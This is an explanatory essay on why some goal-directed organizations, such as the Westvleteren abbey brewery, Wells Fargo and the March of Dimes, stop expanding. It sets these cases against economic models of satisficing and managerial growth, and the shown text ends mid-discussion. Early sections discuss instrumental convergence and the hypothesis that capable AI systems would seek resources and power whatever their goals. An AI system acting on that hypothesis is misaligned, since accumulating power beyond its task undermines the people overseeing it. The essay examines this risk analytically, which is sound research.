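# Why some goal-directed organizations choose not to expand, and what that implies for AI

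## What it means to choose not to expand

*What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) reports that about 90 percent of the roughly six million American firms with paid employees in 2007 had fewer than 20, and that most small firms that survive never grow by much. Some of these firms would grow if they could, but others choose not to. Economists disagree about why they hold back and whether they can keep doing so while rivals grow.

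Saint-Sixtus Abbey in Westvleteren, Belgium, is an unusually clear case of restraint. Its monks are Trappists, a strict branch of the Cistercian order, and they support themselves by brewing beer. In 2005 an American rating website named their strongest beer the best in the world. Cars jammed the country lanes around the abbey, and the monks set up a telephone line for reservations. On the day of the first release, the line received more than 100,000 calls for fewer than 300 cases of beer, according to Garrett's *West Is Best*, a history of the brewery. The abbey charged about €1.50 a bottle, while drinkers in places like the Netherlands paid resellers as much as €20. The monks rationed the beer instead of raising the price or buying more tanks, as most brewers would have done. They have since blocked more than 1,000 customer accounts over irregularities.

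The monks of Saint-Sixtus Abbey are competent at business. They have a laboratory and a modern bottling plant, and beer is their only source of income. But profit is not their main goal, according to Trappist Westvleteren's *About the Saint-Sixtus Abbey*. Sales cover the monks' living expenses, the buildings, the wages of 14 lay workers and the brewery's needs, and the rest goes to charity.

Almost any goal takes money and people, so an organization that is good at reaching its goals should want more of both. This is a simple reason to expect competent organizations to expand. Westvleteren is at least an apparent exception, though it is harder to determine whether such exceptions are stable than whether they exist.

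### The main terms

*Expansion* means growth in an organization's scale: its staff, output, capital or territory. For an AI system, it means growth in the resources the system controls. One measure can rise while another falls, so anyone who says that an organization expanded has to say by which measure. In the year to June 2026, the American bank Wells Fargo increased its assets by 15 percent and reduced its staff by 7 percent, according to its *2Q26 Quarterly Supplement* (2026).

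Holding larger reserves is different from expanding, since an organization can save for bad years without getting bigger. The monks of Westvleteren deliberately keep no cash reserves, according to Michigan Public's *A Sign From Above?* (2012), so they had to sell their beer more widely for a while when the abbey needed rebuilding. Belgian supermarkets sold 93,000 boxes in under 48 hours in 2011, and American shops sold the beer in 2012 at $84.99 for six bottles. Then the monks went back to selling at the gate. The Brussels Times' *Colruyt to sell rare Westvleteren beer as part of Trappist gift set* (2026) reports that the next supermarket sale did not come until November 2026 and took 0.4 percent of the abbey's output.

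An organization is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about some outcome. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) points out that the term covers a wide range, from a thermostat to a system that rebuilds the house, buys research and assembles a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Most organizations presumably fall somewhere between.

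*Maximizing* means choosing the option that scores best, however good the others are. *Satisficing* means searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. Either can lead an organization to grow or to stay small. A firm that maximizes profit stops growing once further growth would lower its profit, and a satisficer whose idea of "good enough" is a national chain will open many branches. The abbey might even be a maximizer, if what it wants is as much seclusion as possible, since a bigger brewery would reduce that seclusion. In 1945 its abbot, Gerardus, complained to the order's General Chapter that the brewery created "too much contact with the world", and the abbey's council decided to shrink it.

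*Bounded ambition*, the broader term, means pursuing a goal only up to some level of scale or resources, even though more is available. The term describes an organization's behavior, whatever the reason for it.

Competition might make bounded ambition less common through *selection pressure*, the tendency of some behaviours to spread because those who show them survive, grow or attract more imitators. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. If brewers who borrow to expand take over the market, the typical brewer becomes one who borrows to expand, even if every cautious brewer stays cautious.

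A different pressure to expand would come from the goal itself. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to drivers who have many destinations but almost all stop for fuel, and argues that this convergence makes advanced AI dangerous. The thesis applies to the abbey, since even monks need money. How much of these means an agent will seek is a separate question. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer rob banks for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity.

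Many people who study AI expect capable AI systems to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this idea but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose final goals are unknown, unless the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Firms, churches and states are also goal-directed systems more capable than any one person, and they have existed long enough to leave a record of what they did when they could have grown. That record interests AI researchers because there is no comparable one for advanced AI, though it may not apply to AI systems, since they don't consist of people as organizations do.

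### Four reasons for staying small

A firm that has stayed the same size for ten years looks much the same from the outside whatever the cause, and there are at least four possible causes.

An organization may have reached its best size. Beyond that point, another office or employee adds more cost than income, and growth would damage the goal it was meant to serve. Hurst and Pugsley suggest that in some trades, such as insurance agencies, this point comes at a small size, at least for a single office.

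Other organizations want to grow but are held back, for example by a shortage of credit, customers or experienced managers. Westvleteren's neighbour St Bernardus was in this position in the 1990s. It had brewed the abbey's beers under licence for 46 years, until the monks took the brewing back in 1992. St Bernardus then found it "very difficult to grow", its sales director told Garrett, and its owners stopped investing until a local businessman bought the brewery in 1998 and put money into it.

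A third possibility is that the organization already has what it wants. Orval, another Belgian Trappist brewery, capped its output because "we have no other needs", as one of its monks told The Independent. Chimay, which belongs to the same order, was increasing its exports at the time. The religious rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether a brewery expands, and each community seems to decide how much is enough.

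Finally, a rule or an owner may forbid growth. In 2018, the US Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets after a series of scandals over its treatment of customers. A founder's will or a parent company's veto can also stop a smaller firm from growing.

Researchers can easily confuse choosing not to expand with being unable to. For example, if wealthier people are more likely to start businesses, the reason could be that a lack of credit holds everyone else back. But Hurst and Pugsley (2016), in *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice*, built a model with no credit limits, and wealth still made people more likely to own a business. In the model, people enjoy running a business for its own sake, and richer people can better afford to do it. People who start a firm for that reason also tend to choose a small one. The link between wealth and ownership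 therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether owners can't get a loan or don't want one.

### The cheap-growth test

One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what the organization would do if growth became easy. In this scenario, *getting* bigger (raising money, training staff, winning customers) would take almost no effort or expense, but the advantages and disadvantages of *being* bigger would stay the same.

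| Why it stays small | If growth became cheap | What would make it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Best size reached | It stays put, because a larger size would still serve its goal less well | New technology or demand that makes a larger size pay |
| Growth blocked | It grows at once | Removing the block |
| Goal satisfied | It stays put and takes the saving as free time, ease or gifts | Greater needs, or a higher idea of what is enough |
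| Growth forbidden | It stays put for as long as the rule holds | Lifting the rule, if those in charge want growth |

Only an organization with blocked growth expands straight away. Telling the others apart requires observing what does prompt them to expand, which the last column lists.

Wells Fargo comes close to a clean test of whether an organization stayed the same size because of a rule or because it was content. While the Federal Reserve's asset cap was in force, the bank's balance sheet barely changed, so nobody could tell from it whether the managers wanted to expand. They did want to. The chief executive, Charlie Scharf, had said that the bank was punching below its weight in most areas of investment banking, according to IFR's *Wells Fargo set to grow CIB as asset cap goes* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after the bank had improved its governance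 and risk management. By the end of June 2026, assets had grown from $1.98 trillion to $2.28 trillion. That October, *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (Shetti, 2026) still linked the bank's greater room to compete for loans to the end of the cap. Some of that growth might have come anyway in a strong economy, but a 15 percent rise after seven flat years makes it hard to believe that the bank had been content with its size.

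Westvleteren is a messier case. An older report in The Independent put its output at 4,500 hectolitres a year, from 70 to 75 brewing days. In 2014 the monks began making two brews on each brewing day, which saved a good deal of energy and labour. Trappist Westvleteren's *The History of the Brewery* explains that production did not change, because the monks had modernised the cellar without enlarging it, and gives output as about 6,000 hectolitres from 42 brewing days. On those figures, each brewing day yielded more than twice as much beer as before. If the monks had kept brewing for 70 days or more and bought the tanks to hold the beer, they could have made about 10,000 hectolitres. They took much of the gain as days without brewing, which is what the test predicts for an organization with a satisfied goal.

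An organization can evidently limit its ambitions without keeping the limit fixed. By 2023 the monks were producing about 7,000 hectolitres a year in 52 brewing days, nearly 50% more than the 4,750 hectolitres Garrett gives for 2000. Michigan Public reported in 2012 that they had brewed the same amount every year since 1945, which may have been true then but no longer is.

The old licence suggests that the monks stayed small partly because growth would have disturbed their seclusion, and not only because they had enough money. Abbot Gerardus had shrunk his own brewery for the sake of quiet, but he let an outside firm brew the abbey's beers and took a small share of the proceeds. The abbey accepted money from growth when that growth happened elsewhere and didn't bring outsiders to the abbey. The reason for staying small also depends on whose goal we consider, since the limit on output expresses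 what the monks want but is simply an owner's rule to a lay employee of the brewery. Real organizations will often have more than one of the four reasons, so the test is better at showing which reason matters most than at assigning each organization to a single category.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who ask whether restraint is stable may be asking whether the organization survives, keeps its market share, or keeps its aim. The answers can differ for the same organization.

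Wells Fargo survived its asset cap comfortably and earned about $5.5 billion in the quarter when the cap ended, but it lost market share because its rivals grew. According to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*, the other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 percent between the end of 2017 and early 2025.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. Suppose restrained firms produce half of an industry's output and never grow, while the output of the other firms grows by 3 percent a year. After 24 years, the growing firms' output has doubled and the restrained firms' share has fallen to a third, even though none of the restrained firms has closed or started expanding.

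A business can also continue after its aim is gone. According to Catholic News Agency's *Achel no longer a Trappist beer, after last monks depart abbey*, the beers produced at Achel, another Belgian abbey, no longer bore the Trappist label after the last monks left. Anyone who counted only breweries could have missed that the community the beer was meant to support had gone.

Bounded ambition can decline in two ways, which require different evidence. Individual organizations may drift from their aims as new people take over or the existing ones come to want more. Or every restrained organization may keep its aim while growing ones take over the market.

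## The view that organizations stop when they have enough

In standard economics textbooks, a firm always prefers more profit to less, so no amount is enough. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, doubted that people and organizations decide this way. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out the alternative now called satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of business on the same idea in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). If they are right, an organization can stay small because its results are good enough. Whether it remains small over time depends on how its standard for "good enough" changes.

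An owner can also stop growing a firm early without satisficing. Someone who enjoys running a small firm may weigh that enjoyment against the money from growth, pick the best combination, and end up with seven employees instead of ten. This owner and the satisficer can appear to behave the same way for years, but they react differently when business improves.

### How satisficing works

Simon's main example is a person selling a house. The seller sets an aspiration level, the lowest acceptable price, of $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first one that is high enough, without waiting for a better one.

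The same procedure for a firm has four steps. Take a bakery whose owner wants a profit of $100,000 a year:

1. The owner sets the aspiration level, here $100,000.
2. If profit falls short, the owner searches for a remedy, such as higher prices, longer hours or a second shop.
3. The owner adopts the first remedy that looks good enough and stops searching.
4. Experience then moves the aspiration level up or down, and the process starts again.

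Whether the bakery grows depends partly on the order in which the owner considers the options. If the owner thinks of raising prices first and that works, the owner never opens a second shop. Simon admitted that no theory predicted the order in which people examine their options, so we can't predict from satisficing alone which bakeries will expand.

Simon had two main replies to the obvious objection that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. The seller may have to accept or refuse $16,000 before anyone offers $25,000, or the extra money may matter so little that treating the two prices as equally good is a fair approximation. These replies have very different implications for growth, because the seller in the first case still wants the higher price and only the seller in the second has enough.

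Simon was mostly concerned with what people can know and calculate. He estimated that a sequence of 16 moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. In a companion paper the next year, he concluded that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimize. A chess player who satisfices stops searching after finding a good enough move, but still wants to win as much as a player who could calculate every variation.

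An appendix to the 1955 paper makes this clearer. Suppose that a seller gets one offer a day for a house, that each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the house must be sold by the third day. On the last day the seller has to accept any offer, and the average offer is $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. Following that rule brings an average of $16,250 from the last two days, so $16,250 is the right cut-off on the first day. In general, the best cut-off on any day equals what the seller can expect from waiting. This seller has an aspiration level and takes the first offer that meets it, but is still maximizing. If waiting becomes easier and the seller can see ten offers instead of three, the first day's cut-off rises to about $18,500.

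Some economists read all satisficing in this way, as ordinary maximizing that takes the effort of searching into account. Simon disagreed, because working out the best cut-off requires nearly complete knowledge of future offers, which real sellers don't have. He thought they start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. This seems right as a description of people. But on either reading, an organization that stops because looking further is hard will probably go further once looking becomes easy. It would expand in the cheap-growth test, so its growth had been blocked before its goal was satisfied. The same would be true of an AI system that satisficed only because searching was hard.

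The theory supports bounded ambition better when an organization has several goals. Simon allowed for a separate threshold on each goal, so that an option is satisfactory only if it meets all of them. Augier (2009), in an account of Cyert and March's work, likewise describes organizations as pursuing several goals that may have no common measure. The monks of Westvleteren need enough income, which sets a minimum size for their brewery, and enough quiet, which sets a maximum. With only the income threshold, nothing would stop them from brewing far more than they need.

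A modest aspiration isn't necessarily a sign of incompetence either. Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, model people in a firm who each choose an option with a payoff between 0 and 1. People keep their option while its payoff meets their aspiration, and otherwise swap it for a random new one. Each payoff has a probability q of changing in each period. The aspiration that gives the best long-run average payoff is 1/(1+√q). If a quarter of payoffs change each period, the best aspiration is about 0.67, and so is the average payoff. People who insist on 0.9 average only about 0.60, because they keep abandoning good options to look for excellent ones that won't last. When only 1 percent of payoffs change, the best aspiration rises to 0.91.

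So settling for less can be an advantage when conditions change quickly. This supports satisficing, but the model covers how good an option is and doesn't measure size. A firm could set a low bar for each new product and still launch hundreds of them.

### How "enough" changes

Simon suggested that aspirations rise when people easily find satisfactory options and fall when they don't, though he called this principle vague. A persistent organization may instead respond to failure by keeping its aspiration and widening its search. The bakery owner who can't reach $100,000 might settle for $90,000 or consider a second shop for the first time.

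Cyert and March turned the adjustment into a formula. Its simplest version, without rivals, is:

A(t+1) = λA(t) + (1 − λ)P(t)

Here A(t) is the firm's aspiration in year t, P(t) is its performance, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how firmly the firm holds to its old aspiration. If λ is 1, the aspiration never changes, and if λ is 0, the firm aims to match last year's result.

Suppose that λ is 0.5, the aspiration is 100 and the firm achieves 120. Next year's aspiration is half of 100 plus half of 120, or 110. If performance stays at 120, the aspiration rises to 115, then 117.5, then 118.75, approaching 120. The firm meets its aspiration throughout, so it has no reason to search or expand. But if performance then slips to 110, the firm falls short of 118.75 and starts looking for ways to do better, even though 110 would have exceeded its aspiration four years earlier.

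This does not guarantee endless growth. If the search fails and performance stays at 110, the aspiration gradually falls back to 110. The formula by itself defines "enough" as roughly the firm's recent performance, so aspirations level off when results do.

Aspirations could climb without any improvement in results if they rose faster than they fell. Simon thought the two speeds probably differed, but he didn't say which was faster. Suppose a firm's results alternate between 120 and 80, averaging 100, and its aspiration moves halfway toward each good result but only a quarter of the way toward each bad one. The aspiration eventually swings between 104 and 112, so the firm's average result always falls short of it. If the aspiration fell faster than it rose, the firm would be easy to satisfy.

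Cyert and March also described how *organizational slack* slows the rise in aspirations. Slack means resources beyond what a firm needs to keep going, such as spare staff or generous budgets. It builds up in good years and absorbs some of the gains before they show up as results, so a firm can prosper for some time without its managers expecting much more. In bad years the firm can use up the slack before it has to lower its aims.

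Comparison with rivals is a bigger problem for the view that organizations stop when they have enough. Cyert and March's full formula has three terms, which Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, give as:

A(t+1) = a₁A(t) + a₂P(t) + a₃C(t)

C(t) is the performance of comparable organizations, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose a firm has an aspiration of 100 and achieves exactly 100 every year, while its rivals achieve 120. The weights are 0.5 on the old aspiration and 0.25 each on its own results and its rivals'. Next year's aspiration is 50 + 25 + 30 = 105. The firm is no longer satisfied, although its own business hasn't changed. If everyone's results stay the same, its aspiration settles at 110, which is out of reach unless the firm does something new.

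If the rivals grow by 3 percent a year, the firm's aspiration keeps rising. After 24 years, the rivals' performance is about 244 and the firm's aspiration is about 165, while its own performance is still 100. A real firm would presumably have given up or started to grow long before then. Rivals can change an organization's aspiration even if they take no customers from it.

Denrell and colleagues distinguish three goals an organization can have: reaching a fixed level, beating some multiple of the average, and outranking a certain share of the others. All the firms in an industry can reach a fixed level of sales, but if every firm wants to be in the top 40 percent by sales, 60 percent of them will be disappointed however large they all become.

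Luo and Shinkle studied how much firms hold on to their old aims, using the sales targets that 388 American public firms set for their executives' bonuses between 2006 and 2016. In 2016, for example, Apple had to reach $215.6 billion in sales and meet a target for operating income for its chief executive to earn his full cash incentive. Because sales measure output, these targets bear directly on expansion, unlike a target for the rate of return.

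The estimated weight on the firm's own sales in the previous year was 0.844. The weight on the previous target was 0.051, and the weight on the industry median was 0.008, too small to distinguish from zero. The method didn't force the weights to add up to 1, but if we scale the two larger ones so that they do, a firm with a target of 100 and sales of 120 would raise its target to about 119 the next year, almost as high as the sales it had just achieved.

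These results are evidence against the idea that "enough" stays fixed, at least in large public companies. They also offer mild reassurance about the influence of rivals, though the median firm in an industry may not represent the competitors that managers watch. In faster-growing industries, firms gave more weight to their old targets and possibly to rivals, but the evidence on rivals was weak.

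The exact numbers are uncertain because past targets and past sales had a correlation of 0.98, which makes their effects difficult to separate. The sample also consists of companies with outside shareholders and bonus schemes, so the results may not apply to organizations with neither, such as a family bakery or an abbey.

Satisficing therefore limits ambition only if something holds down the aspiration level, which otherwise rises with success. A firm commitment (a λ close to 1 in the formula) can do this. So can a goal with a natural limit, such as covering a community's living costs, or a circle of peers who don't grow either.

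### Owners who prefer a small firm

An owner who maximizes can also stop short of the most profitable size if they care about more than profit. Suppose a firm with n employees makes a yearly profit of 100n − 5n², in thousands of dollars. Each extra employee adds less profit than the one before, and profit peaks at $500,000 with ten employees.

Now suppose that the owner dislikes managing people and would give up 30 in profit to avoid managing each employee. The owner then maximizes 100n − 5n² − 30n, which peaks at seven employees. The seventh adds 35 to profit, which is more than 30, but the eighth would add only 25. Profit at seven employees is 455, so the owner gives up 45, or 9 percent of the maximum, to avoid managing three more people, which is worth 90 to the owner.

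In this example, stopping one employee short of the peak costs only 1 percent of profit, and stopping two short costs 4 percent. But the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so an owner who stops at five because each employee feels like a cost of 50 gives up a quarter of the profit.

In the cheap-growth test this owner would stay at seven, because the 30 is a cost of being bigger. But if demand improves and profit becomes 120n − 5n², the most profitable size rises to 12 employees, and the owner expands from seven to nine. A satisficer who wanted a profit of 455 would have no reason to hire anyone, and could even get by with five employees. The monks of Westvleteren looked more like the satisficer when they responded to a gain in efficiency by brewing on fewer days.

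An owner who prefers a small firm ignores rivals' success unless it changes the firm's own profits, so this preference is more stable than an aspiration level that follows other firms' results. It also depends more on who owns the firm. If the owner retires and hands the firm to someone who doesn't mind managing people, the new owner will go straight to the most profitable size.

Such tastes also drive Hurst and Pugsley's model of business ownership, which has no credit limits. People in the model are equally able and differ only in their wealth and in how much they enjoy being their own boss. About half of new American business owners gave nonpecuniary benefits like this one as a main reason for starting. Each trade in the model has a fixed overhead, which determines the size at which average costs are lowest. This natural scale is large for car-making and small for plumbing. A household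 business has only its owner's labor, while a corporation can hire as many people as it needs. Customers in each trade buy from the cheapest seller.

The trade matters because a lone owner bears all the overhead, while a corporation can spread it over many workers. Suppose one person can make 10 units a year before overhead. If overhead uses up 2 units, a lone owner has 8 left to sell. If it uses up 8, the owner has 2 left and must charge four times as much to earn the same income. So people who want the pleasures of ownership pick trades with low overhead, where they lose least by being small. Because they value those pleasures, they also accept less money than they could earn as employees, which helps them match the corporations' prices. Small businesses end up with all the trades below a certain overhead, and corporations get the rest.

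The model is useful because its small owners, who accept lower income for their preference, survive alongside corporations that are free to grow. It can't show that these owners stay small, because it assumes they do. Each household business gets exactly one worker, and the model has no passage of time in which the business could grow. Hurst and Pugsley say the benefits could instead fade as the owner adds employees, much like the cost of 30 above, without changing their main results.

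The pattern of American industry fits the model. In skilled trades such as plumbing and painting, small firms account for roughly 60 to 80 percent of employment among young firms, and about the same share among firms ten to fifteen years old. But small firms would be common in these trades even if every owner cared only about money, because the efficient firm size there is small.

Earnings are a better test, because owners who run a business partly for enjoyment should earn less than comparable employees. The typical small business owner does seem to earn less, but Hurst and Pugsley note that self-employed people leave out about a quarter of their income in household surveys, so some of the gap may come from underreporting. The model plausibly explains why many owners stop expanding early, but we can't tell from this evidence how many stop for that reason.

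### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

Most organizations have goals they can never fully achieve, such as making money or saving souls, but the American charity now called the March of Dimes had an achievable one. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. If organizations stop when they have enough, this one should have wound down once there was an effective vaccine.

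The March of Dimes had a large operation to wind down. By 1954 it was the country's leading health charity and received nearly half of all health donations, according to PBS, although several other diseases were bigger threats to public health. It raised much of this money in small sums through a large network of volunteers. The sociologist David Sills studied these volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*, while the foundation's future was still undecided. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what to do with volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done.

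On April 12, 1955, the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, announced the success of Jonas Salk's vaccine. When reporters asked what came next, he said that the foundation was considering a move into mental health, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled in an oral history held by Columbia University. The foundation instead chose arthritis and birth defects, and Lasker said that she didn't know why O'Connor had changed his mind. In 1958 the foundation's leaders told volunteers that they wanted a flexible force that could take on new health problems as they arose.

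O'Connor and his colleagues had the means and were looking for a goal, whereas the satisficing model describes an organization that has a goal and looks for the means to reach it. Mental health, arthritis and birth defects have little in common medically, but any of them would have given the staff and volunteers something to do. Sociologists call this *goal succession*. Cyert and March's formula doesn't cover it, because the formula only describes how much an organization wants of something it has already chosen to pursue.

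The polio charity had respectable reasons not to close at once. Eleanor Roosevelt pointed out in a newspaper column (Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, 1960) that people who skipped their shots were still catching polio and that earlier patients would need care for a long time. Vaccinating people and caring for patients could have justified a smaller charity for some years, but they don't explain the move into arthritis. O'Connor and his staff may also have cared about health in general and started with polio. In that case, they had not reached their real goal and would have seen no reason to waste a good organization.

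*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support after it broadened its mission, and recovered only after it narrowed its work to birth defects. Some donors may have felt that they had done their part once polio was beaten, as the view predicts. But supporters came back when the foundation adopted a clear new mission, which suggests that the vagueness of the broader one was also to blame.

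Measured by donations or volunteers, the foundation at first shrank, and its leaders accepted a wider mission with fewer resources. It is therefore a good example of an organization that wouldn't stop when it reached its goal, but not of one that expands whatever its goal. It is also a single case, famous partly because the charity survived. Charities that quietly close after finishing their work are easier to overlook, so we can't infer from the March of Dimes how common its choice was.

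## The view that organizations seek growth and are held back from within

After the polio vaccine, Basil O'Connor and his colleagues at the March of Dimes looked for new work for an organization they wanted to keep. Several economists of the 1950s and 1960s suspected that managers of large companies were similarly attached to size. In their theories, managers want the firm to grow, but something inside it holds them back, such as a shortage of experienced colleagues or the owners' insistence on a minimum profit.

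This kind of restraint lasts only as long as the obstacle does. If the obstacle limits only how fast a firm grows, and not its final size, the firm can still become enormous.

### Why managers may want a bigger firm

In most large companies, shareholders own the firm and salaried managers run it. Mujoo writes in *Theory of Firm* that managers want salary, power, status and job security, while shareholders want profits and market share. A bigger firm can give managers more of all four. Large companies usually pay their executives more, and growth creates senior posts for the people below them. Some companies tie pay directly to size, as Apple did with its chief executive's sales target.

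Managers don't necessarily gain by expanding, though. Large companies may pay more because they hire more capable people, in which case a manager who enlarged a firm might not earn much more. Owners can also change bonus schemes.

The theory best fits companies with outside shareholders. Managers who expand such a company too far are mostly spending other people's money, so they can enjoy running a larger company without bearing much of the cost. A plumber who owns her business, by contrast, loses her own money on every van that brings in less than it costs.

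### Managers who maximize sales

The American economist William Baumol proposed a simple version of this idea in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959). In his model, managers try to earn as much sales revenue as possible, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders.

A hypothetical firm can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q, so it has to cut its price to sell more. Each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is (100 − Q)Q − 20Q, or 80Q − Q², which peaks at 40 units, where the price is 60, revenue is 2,400 and profit is 1,600. But revenue, 100Q − Q², keeps rising until the firm sells 50 units.

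Now suppose the shareholders insist on a profit of at least 1,550. The managers can raise output until 80Q − Q² falls to 1,550, which happens at about 47 units. That is 18 percent more than the most profitable output, but profit is only 3 percent lower. As with the owner who stopped at seven employees, a small departure from the most profitable size reduces profit only slightly, so shareholders may find it hard to notice that their managers have expanded too far.

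The shareholders in this example are satisficers, since any profit above 1,550 is good enough for them. This leaves the managers room to expand, which makes the firm larger. So whether satisficing restrains an organization depends on who is satisfied and with what.

Baumol's managers don't want unlimited growth either. With no profit floor, they would stop at 50 units, because selling more would reduce revenue. Managers who cared about the number of units instead, perhaps because more production means more staff, would continue to 80 units, where profit falls to zero. How far a firm expands can depend more on which measure of size its managers care about than on how strict its shareholders are.

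Economists could in principle tell these managers from profit maximizers by seeing whether output changes when overheads rise. Suppose the firm must pay a new annual fee of 30. A profit maximizer still makes 40 units, because the fee is the same at any output. Baumol's managers now need a profit of 1,580 before the fee to leave shareholders with 1,550, so they cut output from 47 units to about 44.5. In practice, overheads rarely change while everything else stays the same.

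### Growth and the threat of takeover

Baumol's example covers a single year. In *The Economic Theory of "Managerial" Capitalism* (1964), the British economist Robin Marris modeled managers who choose a growth rate and keep to it.

Steady growth requires demand for the firm's products to grow as fast as its capital. If capital grows faster, machines stand idle, and if demand grows faster, the firm can't fill its orders. As Mujoo explains, managers in the model raise demand by launching new products, advertising and doing research. Launching products too quickly causes more of them to fail, and advertising and research reduce the profit on each sale. Beyond some point, faster growth therefore lowers the rate of profit, even though the firm needs profit to pay for its new capital.

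Managers can fund more growth by borrowing, running down cash or cutting dividends. But heavy debt can bankrupt the firm, and low dividends annoy shareholders, who may sell. Marris tracked the danger of a takeover with the valuation ratio, the firm's market value divided by the value of its assets. When the ratio is low, an outsider can buy the firm cheaply and replace its managers, so managers limit growth to keep their jobs.

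An example with invented numbers shows how much freedom this leaves them. Let g be the growth rate and p = 0.20 − 5g² the profit rate, so a firm that doesn't grow earns 20 percent a year on its assets. Each year the firm reinvests g for every dollar of assets and pays out the rest, p − g, as dividends, which grow at rate g. If investors discount future income at 15 percent a year, they will pay (p − g)/(0.15 − g) for each dollar of assets. This is the valuation ratio.

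| Growth per year | Profit rate | Dividends per $100 of assets | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | $20.00 | 1.33 |
| 4% | 19.2% | $15.20 | 1.38 |
| 8% | 16.8% | $8.80 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 15.0% | $5.00 | 1.00 |

Shareholders do best at a growth rate of about 4 percent. Managers who feel safe with any ratio of at least 1 will choose 10 percent. After 20 years, the firm will be 6.7 times its original size instead of 2.2 times. Shareholders will have given up more than a quarter of the value they could have had at the start.

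Marris thought the conflict between managers and owners was milder than it sounds, because both benefit from size. In the example, both gain from growth up to 4 percent, and shareholders lose almost nothing if growth is slightly faster. It also takes a lot of pressure to slow the managers down. They choose growth of 8.6 percent even if outsiders bid for any firm with a ratio below 1.2.

A firm that grows too slowly could also attract a takeover by bidders who see potential that its managers aren't using. The danger is small in this example, because a firm with no growth at all has a ratio of 1.33, less than 4 percent below the best possible. Bidders would have to target any firm with a ratio below 1.35 to force it to grow, and even then growth of 0.8 percent a year would be enough to deter them. So the threat of takeover mostly holds growth back here, but it would encourage growth in a firm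 with better prospects. If the firm could grow by 10 percent a year and still earn 20 percent on its assets, its ratio at that speed would be 2, and it would be a bargain for bidders if it stood still at 1.33. Changes in American law provide evidence on whether real managers expand when takeovers become harder.

### Penrose's limit on the speed of growth

The economist Edith Penrose looked for the limit on a firm's growth in how much time its managers have. Mahoney (2009) writes in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)* that her book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) deals with how firms grow and "only incidentally with their size".

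Penrose began from the fact that managers work as a team. They need to know each other, the business and many unwritten ways of doing things. Even clever people hired from outside lack this experience. Tan and Mahoney (2007), in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, explain that decisions inside a firm are too complex to write down as instructions for newcomers. The existing managers have to train the new ones in person while also planning the expansion and running the business.

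If a firm has ten experienced managers, each with a fifth of the year left after running the business, together they have two manager-years to spare. If it takes one manager-year to train a newcomer, the firm can add two managers this year, which is growth of 20 percent. Next year twelve managers will have 2.4 manager-years to spare, so the firm can grow by 20 percent again. It can't grow faster than that, but at this rate its management team grows sixfold in ten years, and the time needed for training doesn't limit how large the firm can eventually become.

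The firm could instead hire four people this year and give each half the training. Next year the ten experienced managers would need all their spare time to finish that training, so the firm couldn't hire anyone. After two years it would have 14 managers, slightly fewer than if it had grown steadily. This pattern of fast growth followed by slow growth is the Penrose effect.

Penrose also thought that experienced managers give a firm a reason to grow. Once a new branch runs smoothly, the people who set it up have spare time. Their knowledge is worth more in this firm than anywhere else, so the firm gains by finding them another project. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, quote her description of managers who look at an idle resource and think "there ought to be some way in which I can use that". The monks of Westvleteren did not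 use the time they saved to grow, but Penrose would not have counted them as a counterexample, because she limited her theory to enterprising firms capable of growing.

Her limit also poorly explains why some organizations stay small for decades. Even a firm that grows only 3 percent a year doubles in size in 24 years. If a competent firm still has seven employees by then, a shortage of trained managers can hardly be the main reason, unless its owner never has time to train someone.

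### Tests of the Penrose effect

If Penrose was right, firms that grow quickly in one period should tend to grow more slowly in the next. Tan and Mahoney looked for this pattern among Japanese manufacturers that had entered American industries. Many people believed that Japanese companies cared more about long-term growth than quick profits, so if these firms slowed down, it was probably not because they had lost interest in growing.

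In *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, Tan and Mahoney (2005) found that fast growth slowed later growth in American industries with strong unions, a lot of international business and much knowledge that is hard to write down. All three plausibly make heavy demands on experienced managers.

Their 2007 study examined which firms could train new managers quickly. It covered 118 investments by 92 Japanese firms that entered between 1978 and 1990, and compared job growth from the first to the fourth year after entry with job growth from the fourth to the seventh. On average there was no Penrose effect, since firms that grew faster in the first period also grew slightly faster in the second.

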